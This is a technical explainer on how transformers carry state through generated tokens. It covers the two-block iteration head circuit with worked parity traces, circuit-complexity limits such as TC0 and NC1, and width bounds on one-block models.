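# How transformers carry state through generated tokens to compute step by step

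## Why repeated computation needs generated tokens

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) and predicts the next one. It uses the same number of layers for each prediction, however hard the question is. But many calculations, such as following a ball under shuffled cups or running a program line by line, need the result of each step before the next can start, and a longer input means more steps. Language models get around the fixed number of layers by writing intermediate results into their own output and reading them back, a practice known as chain of thought.

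Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, reduce such calculations to a simple scheme. There is an input x_1, x_2, …, x_L, a state that starts at some value s_0, and a rule F, the successor function, that makes each new state from the previous state and the next input:

s_t = F(s_t-1, x_t)

Their running example is parity, the question whether a string of 0s and 1s holds an odd number of 1s. The state starts at 0, and F returns 0 if the state and the input are equal and 1 if they differ. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1 it goes like this:

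| Step t | Previous state | Input x_t | New state s_t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last state is 1, since the string has three 1s.

### The parts of a transformer

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the standard definitions. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a second vector, the position encoding, that marks the token's place in the sequence. Each position then has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every later component reads from and adds its output to.

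Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It then adds the weighted average of the values to the residual stream at the current position. When nearly all the weight falls on one position, the head copies information from there. When the weights are equal, it averages over the sequence so far, which is a way of counting.

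An MLP, or feed-forward network, transforms the vector at one position without using the vectors at other positions. One attention step followed by one MLP makes a block, which much of the literature calls a layer. After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final position into a token, appends that token to the sequence and runs again on the longer sequence. This loop is called autoregressive generation, and each run through the stack of blocks is called a pass.

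Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) point out in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that "circuit" has two meanings in this field. Researchers who analyze the internals of trained networks use it for a group of heads and MLPs that together carry out some computation. In complexity theory, it means a Boolean circuit, which is a network of logic gates.

### Three ways to reach a state

A model could compute the fourth parity state by using one block for each update, so that block 1 forms s_1, block 2 forms s_2 and so on. Within a pass, a block can read only what lower blocks have computed at its own position and at earlier ones. If block 1 forms s_1, the next position can use it only from block 2 upward, so s_2 cannot appear before block 2, nor s_3 before block 3. This method therefore needs as many blocks as there are inputs, so a hundred inputs would need a hundred blocks.

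In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) describe the state as moving up the stack of blocks with every input until no blocks are left. They argue that running the same blocks several times within a pass only makes the stack taller, so the state still reaches the top eventually. Even before then, a state that forms high in the stack is unavailable to the lower blocks at every later position. They cite an experiment by Lepori and colleagues on the language model Gemma 2 9B, in which the word "bank" in a story about fishing stayed ambiguous in the lower blocks and was resolved as a river bank only in the higher ones. The lower blocks at later positions had no access to that interpretation, and errors followed.

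For some rules, a model can also skip the intermediate states and compute s_t from scratch, with attention gathering all the inputs at once. Cabannes and colleagues give the product of all the inputs as a hard case. They treat the output of an attention layer as a sum of terms that each multiply at most three of its input variables (one each through the query, key and value). Two layers can then compute products of nine inputs and three layers products of 27, so the depth has to grow with the logarithm of the length. This model of attention is rough, but the logarithmic growth is not just a result of the simplification.

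*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that depth logarithmic in the input length is enough for any scheme with finitely many states and input symbols. Each input defines a function from old state to new state, and the model can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A hundred inputs take seven rounds instead of a hundred updates. One pass therefore needs less depth than the block-by-block argument implies, though a model with a fixed number of layers still has too few for this method once the input is long enough.

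Writing the state out as a token removes the dependence on depth. The model computes s_1 in one pass and emits it. On the next pass, that token enters at the bottom of the stack, where every block at its position can use it, so the next update needs no more depth than the last. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes information within a pass as travelling at most as many steps as there are layers. In its terms, a longer input widens the computation without deepening it, and only a token that the model produces and takes back in adds depth. Only the token's identity travels from the top of the stack to the bottom, so the state has to fit into the vocabulary, which is easy for parity.

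The model still has to find the right input for each update. The iteration head, a two-block attention pattern that Cabannes and colleagues describe, finds that input.

### The limit on a single pass

Merrill and Sabharwal limit what a transformer can compute in one pass by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits. They prove that everything a transformer can compute in one pass, however well it uses its blocks, lies in the class TC0. This class contains the problems that Boolean circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, given AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates with any number of inputs. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least k of its inputs are 1, so it can count in a single step. The proof also places these computations in the uniform version of TC0, where a single program with little memory can generate the circuit for every input length.

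The theorem assumes a fixed number of blocks, MLPs of modest complexity, and numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with the input length n. According to *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (2024), softmax transformers stay inside TC0 even with polynomially many bits of precision. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with a constant number of bits, one pass reaches only AC0, which is TC0 without the counting gates and does not contain parity. Real models use a constant number of bits, so the stricter bound applies to them on very long inputs.

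Merrill and Sabharwal note that the bound concerns exact answers for large n, so a practical model could still solve hard problems on short inputs. The bound also stops applying once the model conditions on its own earlier output, as it does in chain of thought.

The gain depends on how many tokens the model writes. According to results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, a model with logarithmic precision remains in TC0 if the number of tokens grows only logarithmically in n. In their follow-up, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal find that a linear number of tokens adds real power on sequential problems. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that T written steps are enough for any problem that Boolean circuits of size T can solve. With no limit on the number of steps, some constructions simulate Turing machines.

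### What counting can and cannot replace

A transformer can compute parity in one pass, even though the depth argument seems to apply to it. The order of the bits doesn't matter, so the model can count the 1s and check whether the count is even. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a two-layer transformer that does this. Attention in the first layer averages over the input to get k/n, the number of 1s divided by the input length. Attention in the second layer tests whether position k is even or odd.

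A single layer can compute parity if its MLP gets wider as the input gets longer, but not if the MLP's size is fixed. In the construction by Liu and colleagues, which uses a widening MLP, attention adds up the bits and the MLP reduces the sum modulo 2. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that one layer with a fixed-size MLP cannot compute parity. The proof counts how many single-bit flips change the answer on an average input. For parity all n of them do, while for such a transformer the number grows barely faster than the square root of n. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) shows that if a rational function (a ratio of two polynomials) replaces the MLP, the number of heads times the degree of that function must be at least n/4.

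Counting also generalises poorly. Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on parity with 0s and 1s equally likely, then tested them on strings with a different mix. Accuracy fell as the mix moved away from the training mix, and it was worst on counts of 1s that had been rare in training. We would expect this if the MLP had memorised which sums are odd. They also trained a transformer to write out the states, with attention biased toward recent tokens, and its accuracy stayed perfect. Each step uses only one bit of state and one bit of input, so a string with an unusual total still consists of steps the model saw in training.

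Other schemes seem to have no such shortcut. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) describes parity as tracking a light switch that each input either flips or leaves alone. Another task starts with five balls in a row and a list of swaps: 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. Finding where ball 5 ends up requires combining the swaps in order. In algebraic terms, both tasks consist of computing the product of a sequence of elements of a group, which is a set of reversible operations that can be carried out one after another.

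The difficulty depends on whether the group is solvable, meaning that it can be broken down in finitely many stages into pieces where order does not matter. Counting is enough within each piece. Products in any solvable group are therefore in TC0, as *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) recounts from older work by Mix Barrington and others. Products in any non-solvable group are NC1-complete, meaning that they are among the hardest problems in NC1, the class of problems that Boolean circuits with two-input gates solve in logarithmic depth. The rearrangements of five balls form a non-solvable group called S5, and the 60 even rearrangements form another, called A5.

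A group's size has little to do with whether one pass is enough. Merrill and colleagues compare A5 with two other groups of exactly 60 elements: addition modulo 60, and a group called A4 × Z5 in which order matters but which is still solvable. Only A5 is out of reach for one pass, and only if TC0 and NC1 are different classes. Nearly everyone in the field believes they are, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has even proved unconditionally that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) still states the limit with that condition attached. He and colleagues cite a stronger result for A5, that one pass does no better than guessing on long random inputs. This result must also rest on an unproved assumption, since an unconditional version would prove that the two classes differ. A5 is easy when the model writes out each intermediate state, because each pass then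 multiplies only two elements, and a 60-by-60 table covers every case.

### Three test tasks

Cabannes and colleagues study the scheme on three tasks. Every entry in the first column of states below comes from the same input, 1, 0, 1, 1.

| Task | Rule F(s, x) | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binary copying | x | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Parity | s + x modulo 2 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Polynomial iteration | sx + 1 modulo 11 | 1, 1, 2, 3 |

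Copying ignores the previous state, so it tests only whether the model fetches the right input. In the polynomial task, the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and Cabannes and colleagues chose the rule because it makes order matter. If the same four inputs arrive in the order 1, 1, 1, 0, the final state is 1 instead of 3, so counting the symbols no longer gives the answer.

In all three tasks, the sequence consists of a token naming the problem, the L inputs, an end-of-input token (EoI), the L states and a token that ends the sequence, in that order. The parity example is `parity, 1, 0, 1, 1, EoI, 1, 1, 0, 1, end`. The problem token is at position 0, input x_t at position t, EoI at L+1 and state s_t at L+1+t. EoI also stands in for the starting state s_0, because the model predicts s_1 from that position.

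None of the three tasks is of the kind believed to lie outside TC0. Copying is trivial, and parity can be computed by counting. The polynomial task is less obvious, but another theorem of Liu and colleagues covers it by showing that constant depth suffices for every scheme whose underlying groups are solvable. Multiplying by a nonzero x and adding 1 is reversible modulo 11, and such operations generate a solvable group; an input of 0 resets the state to 1. The guarantee is weak in practice because the MLP width in the theorem grows doubly exponentially with the number of states, which is eleven here. Still, if a small model fails at this task without written states, the cause must be its size or its training, because no known theorem rules out a solution.

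Claims about such mechanisms rest on four kinds of evidence. Constructing weights by hand proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Proofs about training address that question, usually for a simplified model. For example, *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) analyzes a single layer without skip connections, whose attention depends only on position. Small trained models show what training produces on a given task, and researchers can cut individual attention links to see which ones matter. Pretrained language models interest people most, but so many mechanisms overlap in them that it is hard to attribute a result to any single one.

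## A two-block circuit built by hand

When a model writes a new state, the previous state is the last token in the sequence. The next input is harder to find because its place among the L inputs depends on how many states the model has already written. The iteration head computes that place from the positions of the last token and the EoI, then copies the input from there. Cabannes and colleagues describe the circuit in words and a diagram, without explicit weights, but weights that implement it are not hard to construct.

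### The operations in order

Suppose the model is about to write s_t. The last token is s_t-1, at position L+t, and everything below happens at that position. (When t = 1, the last token is the EoI.)

1. The first attention head finds the EoI. Its query is the same at every position and matches only the key of the EoI. The value at each position is a code for that position, so the head brings back L+1.
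2. The residual stream already holds the current position, L+t, and the current token, s_t-1. Both have been there since the bottom of the stack.
3. The first MLP computes t = (L+t) - (L+1) + 1. This step is position subtraction.
4. The second attention head uses t as its query. The key at each position is the position code and the value is the token, so the head brings back x_t.
5. The second MLP computes F(s_t-1, x_t).
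6. The output layer turns the result into the token s_t, which goes into the sequence at position L+t+1.

The second query contains t, which exists only after the first head and the first MLP have run. This construction therefore takes two blocks, though that alone doesn't prove one block is too few.

### Parity, pass by pass

Take the parity input 1, 0, 1, 1 again. The inputs are at positions 1 to 4 and the EoI is at position 5. Suppose the model has written s_1 = 1 and s_2 = 1 and is about to write s_3. The last token is s_2, at position 7. These are the keys and values for both heads:

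| Position | Token | Head 1 key: is it the EoI? | Head 1 value | Head 2 key | Head 2 value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | parity | no | 0 | 0 | parity |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | no | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | no | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | no | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | EoI | yes | 5 | 5 | EoI |
| 6 | 1 (s_1) | no | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 (s_2) | no | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Head 1's query is "yes", which matches position 5, so the head returns the value 5. The first MLP computes 7 - 5 + 1 = 3. Head 2's query is then 3, which matches position 3, so the head returns the token there, x_3 = 1. The second MLP receives s_2 = 1 from the residual stream and x_3 = 1 from head 2, and because they are equal, s_3 = 0.

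The other passes work the same way:

| Last token | Its position | Subtraction | Fetched token | New token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EoI (s_0 = 0) | 5 | 5 - 5 + 1 = 1 | x_1 = 1 | s_1 = 1 |
| s_1 = 1 | 6 | 6 - 5 + 1 = 2 | x_2 = 0 | s_2 = 1 |
| s_2 = 1 | 7 | 7 - 5 + 1 = 3 | x_3 = 1 | s_3 = 0 |
| s_3 = 0 | 8 | 8 - 5 + 1 = 4 | x_4 = 1 | s_4 = 1 |
| s_4 = 1 | 9 | 9 - 5 + 1 = 5 | EoI | end |

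The last row shows how the circuit can stop. After the final state, the subtraction points one place past the inputs, to the EoI. The second MLP needs only an extra rule that outputs the end token whenever head 2 fetches the EoI.

These numbers depend on counting the leading task token, `parity`, as position 0. If the count starts at 1, every position moves up by one, so the EoI is at 6, s_2 is at 8 and x_3 is at 4. The difference between the positions of the last token and the EoI stays the same, but the constant changes from 1 to 2, so the position of x_3 is 8 - 6 + 2 = 4.

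### One explicit set of weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, and its methods cover everything the iteration head needs. The programs use a language called RASP, in which `select` compares keys with queries and `aggregate` averages the values at the positions that match. The iteration head takes four lines:

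```
eoi    = aggregate(select(tokens, "EoI", ==), indices)
target = indices - eoi + 1
x      = aggregate(select(indices, target, ==), tokens)
state  = F(tokens, x)
```

Lines one and three become attention heads, and lines two and four become MLPs. Following Lindner and colleagues, we can give each variable its own part of the residual stream and write it as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose place gives the value. Let N be the number of positions and V the size of the vocabulary.

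| Part of the residual stream | Size | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current token | V | token embedding |
| Current position | N | position encoding |
| A constant 1 | 1 | token embedding |
| Position of the EoI | N | head 1 |
| Position of the next input | N | first MLP |
| Next input | V | head 2 |
| New state | V | second MLP |

The attention weights only copy entries from one part to another. Head 1 takes its query from the constant, its key from the EoI entry of the current token, and its value from the current position. Head 2 takes its query from the position of the next input, its key from the current position, and its value from the current token.

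The first MLP is a lookup table with one hidden neuron for each pair (a, b), where a is a possible position of the EoI and b a possible current position. The neuron computes

max(0, 2e_a + 2c_b - 3)

where e_a is entry a of the EoI part and c_b is entry b of the current-position part. This equals 1 if both entries are 1, and 0 if either of them is 0. When the neuron is on, it writes a 1 at entry b - a + 1 of the part for the next input's position. The network never learns to subtract in any general sense; the table simply lists the answers.

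The size of this table depends on the longest input. With L inputs, the EoI is at L+1 and the current position runs from L+1 to 2L+1, so each length adds L+1 pairs. Covering every length up to L_max takes L_max(L_max + 3)/2 neurons, which is 527 for inputs of up to 31 tokens and 2,015 for up to 62. The width of the residual stream grows linearly. With 31 inputs there are 64 positions (the task token, the inputs, the EoI and the states), and the parity vocabulary has five tokens, so the stream has 3 × 64 + 3 × 5 + 1 = 208 dimensions. Because the number of neurons grows quadratically, the full weight matrices grow with the cube of the length, though nearly all their entries are zero. The circuit fails on inputs longer than L_max because the table has no entries for them.

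At the input positions, the first head has no EoI to attend to, since a position cannot attend to later ones. Its weights must still sum to 1, so it returns an average of the positions so far. Tracr uses a beginning-of-sequence token as a default target in such cases. Here the average does no harm, because the head writes it to a part of the stream that head 2's keys and values don't use.

One-hot codes are easy to check but wasteful. The same circuit works if a single number represents each position. Subtraction is then a linear operation, and the first MLP has nothing left to do. Matching t to position j takes a small trick: with (2t, -1) as the query and (j, j²) as the key, the score is

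2tj - j² = t² - (t - j)²

which is highest when j = t. The number of dimensions no longer depends on the length, but the keys grow with its square, so long inputs need high numerical precision.

Lindner and colleagues found a similar change of encoding in a number-sorting program that also computes a target position and then fetches the token there. When they trained a projection to compress the compiled model into fewer dimensions, accuracy stayed nearly perfect, but the model apparently replaced the one-hot target position with a single number. A trained iteration head could likewise use encodings very different from those in the table above. In their standard setup, Cabannes and colleagues use 128 dimensions for inputs of up to 32 tokens, which is too few dimensions for the one-hot layout given here. They add the token and position vectors instead of keeping them apart, and argue that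 later components can still separate the two if the stream is wide enough.

### Why the routing does not depend on F

The rule F appears only in the second MLP, which can also be a lookup table, with one neuron for each pair of current token and fetched token. For parity, the current token is the EoI, 0 or 1 and the fetched input is 0 or 1, which makes six pairs. Two more pairs produce the end token, for a total of eight neurons. Counted the same way, the polynomial task with eleven states takes 143 neurons, and multiplication in the 60-element group A5 takes 3,720. The number of neurons doesn't depend on the length of the input.

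Everything before the second MLP uses only positions and the EoI marker. Switching the task from parity to copying changes which token each of the eight neurons writes, but leaves both heads and the first MLP the same. Cabannes and colleagues make the general point that the attention layers only retrieve x_t and s_t-1, and a large enough second MLP can then approximate any F.

This independence comes from the task definitions. Every task in the scheme uses one input per step, in order, so the number of states written so far determines the position of the next input. In a program with jumps, the next line to read depends on the current state, so the routing would have to take the state into account. The circuit also never uses the leading task token. A single model that handles both parity and copying would need to bring that token to the second MLP, for example with another head that always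 attends to position 0, and the lookup would then run over triples instead of pairs.

### How sharp the attention must be

The trace above assumes that each head puts all its weight on one position. Softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, never quite does this. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so every position gets some weight. If one position scores g higher than n - 1 others, and those others tie, its weight is

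e^g / (e^g + n - 1)

To reach 99%, e^g has to be at least 99(n - 1). The last pass for an input of 31 tokens has 64 positions, so it needs a gap of at least ln(63 × 99), or about 8.7. *Sessa* (2026) proves that even when the other scores differ, the top position gets at least 1 - δ of the weight if it leads the runner-up by ln((n - 1)/δ). In our case, that lead is almost the same number. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), half the weight requires a gap of only about ln n, or 4.2 for 64 positions.

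In the one-hot scheme, a match scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0, so the query and key weights have to enlarge the difference. Standard attention also divides each score by the square root of the key's length, or 8 for a key with 64 entries. The query and key scaling factors therefore need a product of about 70. Scaling both by 9 gives a gap of 81/8, or about 10. Tracr scales the scores by 100 by default, and at that gap the other 63 positions would share about 2 × 10^-42 of the attention weight.

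The circuit still gives exact answers when each head puts only 99% of its attention on the correct token. If head 1 puts 0.99 on the EoI, the correct neuron in the first MLP outputs 0.98 instead of 1. A neuron for a wrong EoI position gets at most 2 × 0.01 + 2 - 3, which is negative, so it outputs 0. The second MLP removes the effect of head 2's misplaced attention in the same way. The output layer then picks the largest entry and writes the corresponding token, so no error carries over to the next pass.

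A gap large enough for one length is too small for a much greater one. With a gap of 8.7, the weight on the right position falls from 99% at 64 positions to about 49% at 6,400. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of positions, n, grows. They also trained a single head to pick the largest item from sets of up to 16. It focused cleanly on the largest item in sets of that size, but its attention spread out as they repeatedly doubled the size.

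They also measured the spread between the highest and lowest attention scores in two pretrained language models reading a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average over all heads was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. With 4,000 tokens, a spread of that size allows at most 7 or 8% of the weight on any one token, and putting 99% there would require a spread of 12.9. The widest spreads were 14.78 in Gemma 2B and 32.74 in Gemma 7B, so some heads could be sharp enough. I wouldn't read much into the averages, because many heads in a language model probably don't have to single out one token. But they do suggest that an iteration head in such a model would have to be unusually sharp.

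The theorem of Veličković and colleagues assumes that the tokens entering the model come from a finite set of vectors, so it doesn't cover positions coded as ever larger numbers. With the score t² - (t - j)², distant positions get almost no weight, and a gap of about 5.3 between the right position and its nearest neighbours is enough to put 99% of the weight on the right position at any length. But this helps only head 2. In head 1 all the wrong keys still tie, and any weight on them now shifts the number the head returns. With 1% of the weight in the wrong places, the EoI can appear up to 0.17 of a position too early for 31 inputs, and half a position for about 100.

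### Where the previous state comes from

*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, January 2026), a survey on multi-step reasoning in language models, describes the iteration head differently, as an attention head that focuses on previously generated tokens to carry interim results forward. In its example of a loop counter, the head attends to "Step 4" to generate "Step 5".

This is a mistake. When the model writes s_3 in the parity example, the previous state is at position 7, but the two heads attend to positions 5 and 3, neither of which holds a written state. The model is already at position 7, so the residual stream there contains s_2 from the start and carries it up to the second MLP, while attention fetches the input. Cutting the attention links to earlier states should therefore break the survey's version but not the iteration head.

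A counter would not need attention if each count were a single token. The next count depends only on the current one, so an MLP could compute it directly. Pan and colleagues are right about the broader point that generated text serves as external memory, but in this circuit the model reads that memory through the token embedding.

Their example does fit a different case. "Step 4" usually takes more than one token, and then the current position holds only a part of the state. Suppose each state is a two-digit number with one token per digit, and there are four inputs as before. The EoI is at position 5, s_1 takes up positions 6 and 7, s_2 takes up 8 and 9, and s_3 will take up 10 and 11. The model now needs two passes for each state:

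| Token to write | Current position | From the residual stream | From attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First digit of s_3 | 9 | second digit of s_2 | first digit of s_2 (position 8), x_3 (position 3) |
| Second digit of s_3 | 10 | first digit of s_3 | both digits of s_2 (positions 8 and 9), x_3 (position 3) |

Attention now has to fetch the previous state as well as the input. With k tokens per state, the first MLP also has to divide the distance from the EoI by k. The quotient plus one is t, and the remainder gives the next token's place in the state. For example, with k = 2, the distance at position 10 is 5, and 5 divided by 2 is 2 with remainder 1, so the model is writing the second digit of s_3. The first MLP can look up all the required positions at once, and several heads in the second block can then fetch the tokens in parallel. Two blocks are therefore still enough, but the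 second block needs up to k + 1 heads, and if its MLP remains a lookup table, the table has to cover every combination of digits.

If the states vary in length, the distance from the EoI no longer determines t, and the model has to find the boundaries between states some other way. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) separates the states with a marker and changes the attention mask so that the tokens of each new state can attend only to the question and the previous state. It also renumbers the positions so that the model computes every state from the previous one in the same way. The mask and the numbering replace much of the position subtraction in the iteration head.

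A model can also avoid the problem by packing the whole state into one position. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) tested this on multiplication and dynamic programming problems, where each intermediate number originally took several digit tokens. It replaced each number with one special token whose vector has ten entries for every digit. The model kept most of its ability to solve the problems, so it does not seem to need the digits spread over several positions. The special tokens are outside the ordinary vocabulary, so the model needs extra input and output layers to handle them.

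### How much state one token can carry

In the two-block circuit, the new state reaches the next pass only through the written token, so later passes can't distinguish two states that produce the same token. One token from a vocabulary of size V can therefore distinguish at most V states, so it carries at most log2 V bits. Parity needs one bit, the polynomial task with eleven states needs about 3.5, and A5 needs about 5.9.

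*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) points out that a sequence of n tokens from a vocabulary of size V has at most V^n versions, so it carries at most n log2 V bits. For a vocabulary of 150,000, *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) puts the limit at about 17 bits per token. At that rate, the theoretical memory thresholds for its benchmark, 110 to 281 bits, would fit into 7 to 17 tokens. In practice, models need far more tokens. In the experiments, describing the state in ordinary language took about twenty tokens per component. A more compact code took about 10.5 tokens per component, but the model decoded it less reliably.

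A hidden vector can in principle hold much more information than a token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares roughly 15 bits for a token with 40,960 bits for a vector of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each, a ratio of about 2,700. This ratio counts every bit of storage as usable information. To use the full capacity, a network would have to tell all the possible vectors apart, which is very unlikely.

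The limit also applies only to the route from the top of the stack back to the bottom. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, note that activations from earlier passes remain in the model's cache, where higher blocks can read them. A model with more than two blocks could therefore carry some of its state outside the written token. To widen the route back to the bottom, they combine each written token with the top-layer vector from the previous pass and use the result as the next input.

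They trained models with one billion parameters this way, on up to 400 billion tokens of text. With the same weights, the models did better on maths and coding problems when decoding with the feedback than without it. They attribute the gain to the wider channel, because the number of dependent steps per token grows in the same way with or without the feedback. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the channel's width, since the feedback also gives the lower blocks access to a more fully processed version of the past. Cabannes and colleagues had already called the need to write every state as a token "arguably a shortcoming" of the architecture, and suggested that keeping the state inside the model would work better for complex tasks.

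## How many blocks are needed

The iteration head uses two blocks, which are enough for any task in the scheme, under a few conditions. One block cannot run the iteration head, but it can produce correct states in other ways if it is wide enough. For inputs of varying length, the width it needs grows with the length of the longest input.

Two blocks are enough under fairly mild conditions. Inputs have to stay below some maximum length, because longer inputs need more precise position codes. Each state has to fit into one token. The second MLP also has to be able to compute F, which Cabannes and colleagues assume. If states and inputs could be any tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, a lookup table for F would need 22.5 billion entries. In their conclusion, Cabannes and colleagues ask more loosely for enough feedforward layers after the two blocks. A hard F may therefore take extra blocks,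 even though finding the input never takes more than two.

### Why one block cannot aim at the next input

Cabannes and colleagues do not prove that one block is too few. The following argument is simple, but it does not come from their paper or any other source. Compare an input of four tokens with an input of five:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Next input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
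| L = 4 | parity | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | x_4 | EoI | s_1 | s_2 | x_3 |
| L = 5 | parity | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | x_4 | x_5 | EoI | s_1 | x_2 |

At position 7, the model needs x_3 when L = 4 and x_2 when L = 5. In a one-block model, a head at position 7 computes its query only from the token there and the position code for 7. Suppose the two sequences have the same x_2, the same x_3, and a 1 at position 7. Then the query, the keys at positions 2 and 3, and the two attention scores are the same in both sequences, so the ratio between the two attention weights is also the same. If the head gives position 3 a weight 99 times that of position 2 when L = 4, it does the same when L = 5, even though the model then needs x_2.

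Adding heads to the block doesn't solve this. Another head can find the EoI, but its result arrives only after the block has formed all its queries. The keys can't contain the length in any block, because the inputs come before the EoI and no position can attend to a later one. So the query has to contain information about L, which is possible only from the second block on.

### Ways around the argument

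The argument shows that one block can't point a head at x_t when the length varies. A one-block model can still write the correct states if it gets the length some other way or doesn't need to point a head at x_t. Unless a source is named, the cases below are also inferences from the circuit, not published results.

If every input has the same length L, x_t is always L places before the current position. With L = 4, the model attends to position 1 from position 5 and to position 2 from position 6. The query then depends only on the current position, so one block is enough. One block is also enough if the position codes reveal the length. Some theoretical models allow this, including the one in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026), where the position encoding may depend on the input length.

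A model can also write the step number into the state token. If the token for s_2 = 1 is "2, 1" instead of "1", the model reads the 2 from the current token and attends to position 3. The MLP then writes "3, 0". This needs only one block, but the vocabulary has to grow with the maximum length.

Sometimes the model doesn't need to select an input, because the order of the inputs doesn't matter. The one-layer parity construction by Liu and colleagues adds up the bits, but this gives only the final state. To write s_3, the model has to add x_1, x_2 and x_3 but not x_4, which requires information about the current step. Summing therefore doesn't give a narrow one-block model a way to write the states.

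The most general way around the argument is to copy every input. A head can attend equally to all the inputs and write each into its own part of the residual stream, along with the position of the EoI. The MLP then picks out the relevant input. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) make a more general point in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*: once a vector has as many dimensions as the sequence has tokens, it can hold the whole input, and an unrestricted MLP can compute any function of it.

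This requires a larger MLP. In a lookup table, each neuron now has to check the position of the EoI, the current position, the current token and one of the copied inputs at once. For parity with up to 31 inputs, that takes 1,953 neurons, compared with 535 in the two MLPs of the two-block circuit. For multiplication in A5, it takes about 1.7 million, compared with 4,247. The two-block circuit is so much smaller because it finds the position first and applies F afterwards, so the sizes of the two tables add instead of multiplying.

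### How wide one block has to be

A counting argument, again not from any source, shows that a one-block model can't avoid this kind of copying. Suppose inputs have up to 31 tokens. At position 32, the model needs input x_1 if L = 31, x_2 if L = 30, and so on to x_16 if L = 16. In all these cases, x_1 to x_16 are at positions 1 to 16.

For a given current token, the query at position 32 is always the same. Each head therefore collects the same numbers from positions 1 to 16, whatever L is: a weighted sum of their values, and the total weight before normalisation. It turns out that we can recover all 16 inputs from these numbers:

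1. Set L = 31. The model writes s_1, which reveals x_1.
2. Set L = 30 and fill in s_1. The model writes s_2, which reveals x_2.
3. Continue until L = 16, which reveals x_16.

None of these runs uses anything from positions 1 to 16 except the collected numbers, so those numbers must hold at least 16 bits. The current token can be the EoI, 0 or 1, which makes three possible queries and three sets of numbers. For H heads that each return m numbers with p bits of precision, the requirement for inputs of up to L_max tokens is

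3 × H × (m + 1) × p ≥ L_max / 2

This applies to parity and even to copying, since in both tasks the old and new states together determine the input. For inputs of up to a million tokens, the left side must be at least 500,000. Two blocks need only a fixed number of dimensions, with precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length.

The bound is too weak to limit the models that Cabannes and colleagues trained. A vector of 128 32-bit numbers holds 4,096 bits, far more than their inputs of up to 32 tokens require. The bound is therefore consistent with their report that a one-block model learned to write correct parity states. If a one-block model of that size failed on another task, the reason would have to be the size of the MLP or the difficulty of training rather than the bound.

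### The k-hop task

Sanford and colleagues prove a related bound for a task they call k-hop induction heads, in which each step determines where the next one looks. A hop starts from a token, finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the same token, and moves to the token right after it. The task is to make k hops from the end of the sequence and return the token where the last hop lands.

Their example is the string `baebcabebdea`, whose last letter is at position 12:

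| Hop | Start | Earlier occurrence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a, position 12 | position 6 | b, position 7 |
| 2 | b, position 7 | position 4 | c, position 5 |
| 3 | c, position 5 | none | no answer |

The 2-hop answer is therefore c. Writing the intermediate letter doesn't preserve enough information to find it. If the model writes b and then looks for the last b before it, it finds the one at position 9 and returns d. The state of this computation is a position, not a letter, so the written tokens have to encode the position.

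Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-block model with an input of N tokens must either generate at least k tokens before the answer or have H × m × p at least of the order N/k^6, where H is the number of heads, m is the dimension and p is the precision. This product measures how many bits the heads can deliver to one position, and Kolaitis and Sengupta call it the width of a transformer. The bound holds even if the MLP can compute any function.

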